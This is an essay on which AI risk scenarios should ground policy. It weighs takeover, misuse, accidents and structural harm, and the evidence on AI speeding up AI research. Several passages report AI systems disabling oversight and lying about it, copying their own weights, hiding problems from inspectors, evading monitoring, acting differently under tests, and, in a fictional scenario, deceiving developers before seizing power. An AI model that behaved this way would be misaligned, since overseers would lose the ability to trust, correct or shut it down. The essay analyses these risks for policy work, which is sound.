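# Which risk scenarios should ground AI policy: takeover, misuse or structural harms

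## The four kinds of risk and what it means to base a policy on one

Campaigners, researchers and some of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to regulate it, but for different reasons. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control and replace people altogether. Others worry that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, that it will fail in hospitals and on roads, or that a handful of firms will gather power while other people lose their livelihoods. Those who fear replacement often expect that within months or a few years, AI will outperform people at nearly all work and displace them from it or from power. This scenario, called rapid human replacement, may never happen. If it doesn't, how much of the case for regulating AI remains?

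The question is hard to answer as it stands, because "the case" is really several cases about different harms. Four terms keep them apart.

In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its wishes, and at worst cause human extinction. For example, a system might run a company's research, copy itself onto computers elsewhere, earn money, and eventually become too entrenched for any government to switch off. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, a system does not need to be conscious or hostile to cause harm through its own decisions. Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, which covers any case where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly.

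Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting a pedestrian. Structural harm comes from incentives, competition or the distribution of power, with no single person or system at fault. If every firm in a trade replaces its junior staff with AI because its rivals have done so, a generation may be unable to enter that trade, even though no firm meant to exclude them and every system worked as intended.

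The four categories overlap because misuse, accident and structural harm describe causes, while takeover is an outcome that more than one cause could lead to. In the usual story, takeover starts with misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it is an extreme kind of accident. In a slower story, called gradual disempowerment, the cause is structural, because competitive pressure leads people to hand over one role after another to AI systems. Takeover has its own category mainly because the people who fear it ask for different policies.

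### Where the sorting came from

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division left out a great deal. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

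A technology can also do damage when nobody abuses it and it works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent but still disputed interpretation, this helped to cause the war and widen it. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

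AI and the pressures people act under affect each other. AI might make it easier to track another country's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would give even a defensively minded government a reason to escalate early in a crisis. Existing pressures also shape how AI systems fail. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

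The idea of structural risk changed as it spread. Within months, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) listed structural risks beside accidents and misuse, and narrowed those two to technical accidents and direct misapplications. This made structural risk a third category rather than a way of looking at all risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues against the change. Any accident or misuse may have structural causes, so on this view it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

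In 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided AI risks into four areas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by the remedies they call for, which depend largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated; Google DeepMind (2025) calls them "accidents" in its blog post about the paper. Structural risks involve many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

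Here, a system causes harm "knowingly" if it could in principle have predicted the harm from what is in the system or its training. A lending model that turns down minority applicants because of something it learned in training therefore counts as misaligned, even though it has no plan or malice. A chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lay outside the system.

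Shah and colleagues set mistakes and structural risks aside. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and they think structural risks are hard for a developer to address because doing so often requires new norms or institutions. This is a sensible choice for a developer but a poor guide to what a government should leave out, since making norms and institutions is a government's job.

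The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability, such as invented legal citations, and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report examines two of them, effects on labour markets and effects on human autonomy. European regulators use "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons as a systemic risk (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*), while the *International AI Safety Report* puts them under malicious use.

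### One bank, three labels

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own, rather than only answering questions) to move customers' money to safety when it detects fraud. A rival starts advertising instant protection. To keep up, the bank's managers drop the rule that an employee must approve large transfers. One night the agent empties 4,000 accounts that had no fraud into an account the bank does not control, and by morning most of the money is gone.

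Under the division that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised, this counts as an accident, and attention goes to the agent. From their structural perspective, it resembles the Uber crash, since the bank had a safeguard and removed it because of a competitor.

Under DeepMind's scheme, the answer depends on why the agent moved the money, which the customers would never see. If the agent relied on a list of safe accounts, and another firm had supplied a wrong number that the agent had no means of checking, the loss counts as a mistake. If its training rewarded it for every account it "secured", and it learned to move money whether or not there was any sign of fraud, the cause lies inside the system and the same loss counts as misalignment. The race with the rival probably does not make the case structural, since one stubborn manager could have kept the approval rule and prevented the loss. The case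 would be structural if any manager who insisted on the rule would have lost the job to someone willing to drop it.

Under Bengio and colleagues' classification, the bank has suffered a malfunction, specifically a reliability failure. The bank has not lost control in their sense, because it can turn the agent off. They treat the pressure to put speed ahead of safety as an obstacle to managing risk rather than as a systemic risk.

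| Scheme | The emptied accounts | The race with the rival | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with structural causes | A cause that policy should address | Not discussed |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment, depending on what the agent "knew" | Structural only if no single change would have prevented the loss | Mainly misalignment |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction (reliability) | An obstacle to managing risk | Malfunction (loss of control) |

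### Whether "accident" lets people off

The bank's managers would no doubt call the loss an accident. Krueger (2023) criticizes that label in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He expects that without regulation companies will deploy AI recklessly, as they would any technology whose harms can fall on outsiders. He argues that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, in his view, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He attributes the large majority of existential risk from AI to structural causes and compares it to climate change.

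Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the term that sounded as though nobody did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for the distinction between an AI system that kills everyone against its operators' wishes and one whose operators want that outcome. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming he means the second.

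Shah seems right about the word and Krueger about the pair. Intent and blame are separate matters, and a choice between "accident" and "misuse" leaves little room for harm that nobody wanted and somebody should have foreseen. Lawyers have finer steps. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists them:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of it;
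- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

The bank's managers presumably knew why the approval rule existed, so on this ladder they look reckless. Under the broader definition, which depends only on intent, the loss is still an accident, even though they are to blame for it.

The deeper difficulty is that a single harm can have several kinds of cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, but acknowledges that many real cases combine several causes or don't fit the categories at all. Chin replaces fixed categories with seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether the system succeeded at something bad or failed at something good, and whether the damage spreads to outsiders. These dimensions would describe the bank's disaster better than any one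 label, but they would be hard to fit into the opening clause of a law.

### What a scenario has to supply

Labels matter because lawmakers act on accounts of what caused a problem. *Establishing Causality*, a chapter in an open textbook on public policy, calls these accounts "causal stories" and says people use them to argue for particular solutions. A later chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, lists Deborah Stone's four types: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. An accidental cause in Stone's sense is like a hurricane, which is nobody's fault, so a lawmaker who understands "AI accident" that way will see nobody to regulate.

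A scenario can ground a policy only if it identifies a harm worth preventing, a party whose conduct the law can change, and a reason to act by a certain time. In a takeover scenario, the harm is immense and the relevant parties are the few developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Acting early is urgent because there would be no second try. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that society cannot wait to observe severe risks before deciding how to respond. For misuse, the relevant parties are the attackers, who may be hard to find or deter, and therefore also anyone who could keep the tool from them. For accidents, the party is usually the firm that built or deployed the system, and regulators can often learn from one failure before the next.

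Structural harm is the awkward case because, by definition, it has no responsible party. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must cover whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. One undisclosed case was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that these harms fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account. Their figures measure what companies tell investors, not how much damage occurred, but they suggest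 that firms will not deal with such harms unprompted, and that a law against them has to create the responsible party, for instance by giving a public authority the power to impose costs.

The choice of scenario also matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want may also do what malicious people want. The paper holds that alignment without this added risk is possible in principle. But a government that funded alignment research out of fear of takeover would still have to decide who may give the systems instructions.

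### Likeliest, worst and needed

People who argue about AI policy often don't separate the questions of which risk is most likely, which would be worst, and which one a given law is based on.

The most likely risks are not always the most severe. Bengio and colleagues document scammers who already use cloned voices to trick people into sending money. They describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, which some experts consider implausible and others think could end in human extinction. One way to compare such risks is to multiply probability by damage, so that a 1% chance of losing a billion dollars counts as much as the certain loss of ten million. However, experts do not agree on a probability for takeover. Even a good estimate would not settle what to do, because the value of a law depends on how much of the harm it would prevent and what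 drawbacks it would have. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion in their report does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action.

We can test which risk scenarios a law depends on by removing one at a time and asking whether the law's benefits would still outweigh its drawbacks. A rule that an employee must approve large transfers by AI agents would easily pass this test without takeover. It might pass even without accidents, because it would also stop a thief who had tricked the agent. But without takeover, supporters of a ban on training any model above a certain level of capability would have to show that misuse or some other harm is bad enough to justify the ban on its own.

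The same test applies to speed. The definitions of misuse, accident and structural harm don't require AI to overtake people at nearly all work. A fraudster needs only a convincing voice clone, and a badly supervised agent can empty accounts without being competent at banking. Someone who shows that rapid human replacement will not happen may therefore have defeated the case for some laws but hardly weakened the case for others, and still has to say which are which. Likewise, if advocates of regulation win support for a law by talking about extinction when its clauses deal with fraud and faulty products, they have given the public the wrong reason for it, even if the law is good.

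## Takeover: the argument and how much of it depends on speed

A takeover could be quick or slow, though people who argue about it often have only the quick kind in mind. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems come to exceed human ability in nearly every field that matters for gaining power, such as research, planning, persuasion and computer security. *It makes no difference how long this takes.*
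2. Some of these systems have aims their developers did not intend. *This doesn't require speed either, though haste makes it likelier.*
3. Those systems can act on their aims, and do. *This could happen at any pace.*
4. People do not correct the error in time. *Here speed matters.*

If all four are true, the result is a takeover. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar argument and allows until 2100 for its conclusion to come true, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Someone who expects slow progress could accept every step of Dung's argument.

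Misalignment can arise in ordinary training because developers do not specify a model's aims directly. They reward it for scoring well, and it may learn something other than what they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

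The usual explanation for why a system with slightly wrong aims would seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. An agent whose goal is to keep a warehouse full will fail if someone switches it off, and will do better with more money and less interference. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) about agents that learn by trial and reward. For most of the rewards such an agent could have, its best strategy is to keep a range of options open, which is a kind of power. But the proof is about the best strategy, and a trained model's behavior may be far from it. The proof is a reason to look for power-seeking in real systems, but it doesn't show that any of them seeks power.

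Whether people act in time depends on how fast the danger grows and how fast they notice it, agree on a remedy and apply it. Rapid progress makes it easier to act too late, but people can also respond too late to a slow problem. British officials knew by about 1930 that asbestos ruined workers' lungs, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999, even though the material itself had become no more dangerous.

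### The fast version

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. By March 2027 its systems write code better than the best human programmers, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with people alone, rising to about fifty times as fast by September. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

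OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. China is only months behind, so the committee in charge decides to keep using Agent-4. The system designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the government and the armed forces come to rely on that successor. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In an alternative ending, the committee slows down and has the company build models whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives.

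Speed matters in this scenario because it leaves a dangerous system in one company's hands before outsiders understand it, and makes a pause of a few months look like surrender. The takeover itself is gradual. Nearly three years pass between the warning signs and the killing, while people give the system more responsibility.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, that the systems will therefore have strange aims that nobody chose, and that one much cleverer than people would defeat them by means they could not foresee. They do not say when this would happen. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, but their methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, much as a space probe must work without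 repairs after launch.

This argument depends less on calendar time than on how much more capable the first dangerous system is than the last safe one. If each system is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, what developers learn from one probably applies to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even gradual progress includes a first moment when a takeover would succeed. That is true, but developers would reach that moment with far more relevant experience. The two sides' underlying disagreement is over whether that experience would be enough.

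### The slow version

Now suppose that, over fifteen years and without any dramatic event in a laboratory, power companies, banks, ports and armies hand more and more of their operations to AI agents from half a dozen developers. Many of the agents learned in training to hide problems from inspectors, because agents that reported problems scored worse. Every few months an inspector catches one and the developer retrains it. Retraining stops some agents from hiding problems but teaches others to hide them better. (Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for evading oversight can teach them to evade the monitoring.) Eventually the inspectors are AI systems too, and nobody remembers how to run the power grid by hand. When a government orders a shutdown, the agents work around the order as they have worked around other obstacles, and nobody can enforce it.

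This is still a takeover story, even though no agent in it is far ahead of the others or improves itself. It requires misaligned agents, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system followed its instructions.

The slow version gives people many more chances to respond. Each agent that an inspector catches is a warning, and somebody can then change the training, the contract or the law. Rapid progress removes most of those chances and makes it more likely that one developer gets so far ahead that no other system is strong enough to expose or resist the leader's.

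How far models advance while a regulator prepares a rule depends heavily on the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tracks the longest ones that models can complete. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of these tasks has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If a regulator needs 18 months after a failure to put a rule into effect, models will by then handle tasks roughly six times as long at the slower pace and about 23 times as long at the faster one. The ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make models more dangerous, but a rule written for the old systems may fit the new ones badly.

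### Hanson: no venture has outgrown the world

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years against "foom", the idea that one AI project could suddenly overpower everybody else. But in early 2023 he wrote that within the next few centuries the world economy would probably go through a transition of about a decade, most likely because of AI, after which it would double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

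Hanson doubts that a single venture could make this leap alone, since ventures and innovations have always been tiny compared with the world economy. Foom would require one venture to find an extraordinarily powerful innovation and keep its rivals from using it. Its AI system would also have to manage a suddenly enormous organisation and have plans of its own that the usual tests miss. Hanson accepts that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and large parts of the world grew together in each case.

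Hanson expects control to be imperfect, as it already is. Managers enrich themselves at the expense of owners, and generals occasionally seize countries. He thinks that even if AI made such losses two or four times as large, people could bear them and still grow richer, provided each venture remained a small part of the world. He would leave most work on controlling AI until there are concrete systems to study, arguing that nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations.

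One reply is that a small group can seize power without first outgrowing the economy. Officers who stage a coup need control of the army and the broadcasters, but their share of national income hardly matters. An AI system with exceptional skill at hacking or persuasion might also need only a small share of the economy. Another reply is that Hanson's many small ventures protect people only if they fail independently, and a thousand firms that run copies of the same model share its faults.

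Hanson's objection seems to me strong against a lone project that conquers the world in a few weeks, but much weaker against the slow version, which doesn't require any project to get ahead. His case for waiting has also weakened since 2023, when he could point out that chatbots were nothing like self-improving agents with hidden intentions. The leading companies now use agents to help build their next models, so by his own standard there are concrete systems to study.

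### Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but product development and adoption have their own speed limits.

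Electricity is their main precedent. Electric motors made no visible difference to productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was in effect flagging cases that doctors had already recognized. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to move slowly.

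Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing availability with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that their argument therefore holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

This is a persuasive argument against rapid human replacement across the economy. But the fast takeover scenario begins inside an AI company, where those speed limits are weakest. A company that uses its own systems for research doesn't have to protect patients or persuade customers first. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher by agent use went from modest use of coding agents in January to more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A system that escaped from a laboratory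 also wouldn't have to wait for customers such as hospitals to buy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that much valuable knowledge comes only from experiments on people and organisations, such as tests of drugs or economic policies, and that societies won't allow these to multiply without limit. A hostile system might ignore the ethics, but it could not make a disease run its course faster. This suggests that even a very capable system would need some time to turn intelligence into power, though how much is unclear.

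Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hardly an objection to the slow version, because the agents in that story came to run the power grid through decades of gradual adoption. To answer it, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that people stay in charge as adoption proceeds. They do predict this, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

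If AI speeds up AI research, the fast takeover scenario becomes more credible. The leading companies published unusually detailed evidence on this in 2026, but it is mixed.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected research to speed up by less than these figures might suggest, partly because experiments also need computing power. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still worried. He called for companies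 to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

In November, OpenAI followed up with estimated success rates for agents working without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Some researchers used agents heavily, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day.

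In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

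Part of the conflict is about words. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is far from doing it alone. Huxiu's *AI 开始"自我改进"，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks whether self-improving AI means we are finished, reports that AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The article also accuses AI executives of promising investors salvation while warning Congress of danger. The accusation is harsh, but companies do have reasons both to exaggerate their progress and to play it down, so an outside check is better evidence than either statement.

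The best outside estimate of how fast AI capabilities are advancing comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other outsiders cannot check the estimate.

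Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects rapid AI progress to end very badly, took the estimate to mean that reality was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Two weeks later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reality was far behind it. Naam compared forecasts with data on the work agents do inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, *AI 2027* implied that agents could handle tasks more than 110 times as long as those they managed at either company.

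Both could be right, because they measure different things. Thousands of agents that each finish a two-hour job can double the pace of a laboratory, even if none of them could run a project for a month. The fast takeover scenario requires both that doubling and AI systems that can pursue long plans without help, and Naam's comparison is evidence against the second requirement.

Huxiu also lists Amdahl's law among the barriers to an intelligence explosion. Under this law, the parts of a job that stay slow, such as waiting for computing power or deciding which idea to pursue, limit how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose AI takes over half of a laboratory's work and does it ten times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 55% of the original time, and the speed-up is only 1.8 times. For the fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027*, no more than 2% of the work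 could continue at the old pace.

Judgement may be one of those slow parts. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and it is hard to train them that way for tasks like choosing a research direction. It is unclear whether this weakness will last. In their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the same METR researchers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

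Some forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March one model was already estimated at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

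AI probably speeds up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one leading company. That already leaves less time to correct mistakes, whether or not an explosion follows. But the 2026 evidence does not show that research can continue at great speed without people, which the fast version of the takeover argument requires.

### How strong is the evidence that people could lose control?

Even very rapid progress would not produce a takeover if people could always switch the systems off. According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control only if AI systems had the ability to undermine it, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The people who deploy the systems largely determine that setting. An agent that can rent computers and move money has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

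Researchers have seen some of the abilities needed for takeover in laboratories. When told to pursue a goal "at all costs", models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One model copied files presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and agents lost track of long tasks. When models misbehaved, they usually made basic mistakes or got caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

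Some of that is already out of date, because agents have quickly learned to handle longer tasks. Events since then have also tested people's ability to correct mistakes. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It successfully corrected the problem by shutting down the service it used for training and restoring it under tighter restrictions. But when OpenAI later restricted work on one class of model, about 85% of the computing capacity this freed went to other models, which shows how pressure returns after a correction.

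To assess the quality of the laboratory evidence, Uuk and colleagues chose 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025 and sorted them by eight properties that could help a system escape control. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority. Studies with a serious flaw on any of these criteria counted as "speculative", those that mostly called for caution as "weak" evidence, and those that were mostly sound as "strong". The researchers then rated each property plausible or implausible according to the direction of the result.

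The authors also worked out how the judgements would change under stricter and more generous scoring:

| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (as with the coin) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
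| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by a loophole) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

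They call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They did not calculate an overall risk, because nobody knows how the eight properties combine. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. The deception experiments, for example, mostly gave models a goal and strong hints, so they reveal little about whether a model would deceive people unprompted.

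The modest result is more believable because the study's first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger. They also favoured influential studies, which were probably more alarming, and still found only weak support.

The finding on situational awareness is harder to accept. Uuk and colleagues judge the property weakly implausible, but Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. The two groups mean partly different things by it. Uuk and colleagues wanted evidence that a model knows about itself and has not merely memorised public tests, and the strongest study they found, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), counted against this. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, the results will be too reassuring, however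 it recognises the test.

Uuk and colleagues say policymakers should treat their assessment as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". The systems they assessed were a generation old, and dangerous behaviour might appear only in more capable ones. Good evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to copy itself across the open internet. They recommend more realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting, but not at the expense of work on risks with stronger evidence.

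Phuong and colleagues produced evidence against two of the properties, and repeated results like theirs on newer models would be a reason to worry less. A sceptic could complain that the fear of takeover is impossible to refute because weak evidence never counts against it, but these results show that the complaint goes too far. The study does leave out cases where people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, which is how much of the slow version happens. Laboratory tests of models can't measure how far that has gone. Somebody would have to visit the power companies and banks and ask whether their staff could still run things with the agents switched off.

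## Misuse: attacks by people, and whether to restrict AI or strengthen defences

As the fraudster with a cloned voice shows, misuse requires neither a takeover nor AI that can replace workers. The system only has to be useful to somebody who wants to hurt other people. (Agents that attack without being told to are a separate problem, and count as accidents.)

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe doesn't hold attackers back either, because a criminal who wants to use AI to hack a hospital can start right away. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They base their optimism about misuse instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well a society prepares.

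A recent case shows how little an attacker may need to do. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without explaining how. Ninety minutes later, it had found and exploited a flaw. Faster AI progress would give such attackers better tools sooner, but this attack worked with existing AI.

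### A biological attack as a chain

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks but could be far deadlier. To carry one out, a person has to want to do it, learn how, obtain the materials, produce something that works and release it. Failure at any step ends the attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people seriously intend an attack over some period. One in ten learns enough to attempt it. One in five of those obtains the materials, one in twenty of those who do produces something that works, and half of those who produce it release it. That gives an average of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 attacks per period, or one every two periods.

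Suppose instead that an AI model helps only with knowledge, so that four in ten people learn enough instead of one in ten. If the newcomers do as well as everyone else at the later steps, the expected number of attacks also quadruples, to 2. But they probably won't, because people who could have learned the science without AI are more likely to have laboratory training. If only one in 200 of the newcomers with materials can produce anything that works, the expected number rises from 0.5 to just 0.65.

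| Expected number who get past each step (invented) | Without AI | With AI, newcomers equally skilled | With AI, newcomers less skilled | With AI, newcomers equally skilled, suppliers check buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Knowledge | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Materials | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Production | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Release | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

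Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Here it is 1.5 attacks if the newcomers are equally skilled, but 0.15 if they are not. So knowing that AI makes people four times as likely to acquire dangerous knowledge isn't enough to work out how much more likely an attack has become.

In the last column, suppliers check their customers, so only one would-be attacker in twenty obtains materials instead of one in five. This returns the total to its level before the AI model existed, even though nobody has restricted the model. The model still adds some risk, because the same checks in a world without it would have cut the total to 0.125.

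The example leaves out several factors that could increase the risk. AI might help with more than one step, and the gains would multiply. People who would otherwise have thought the task hopeless might also decide to try. A group could recruit someone with the skills its other members lack.

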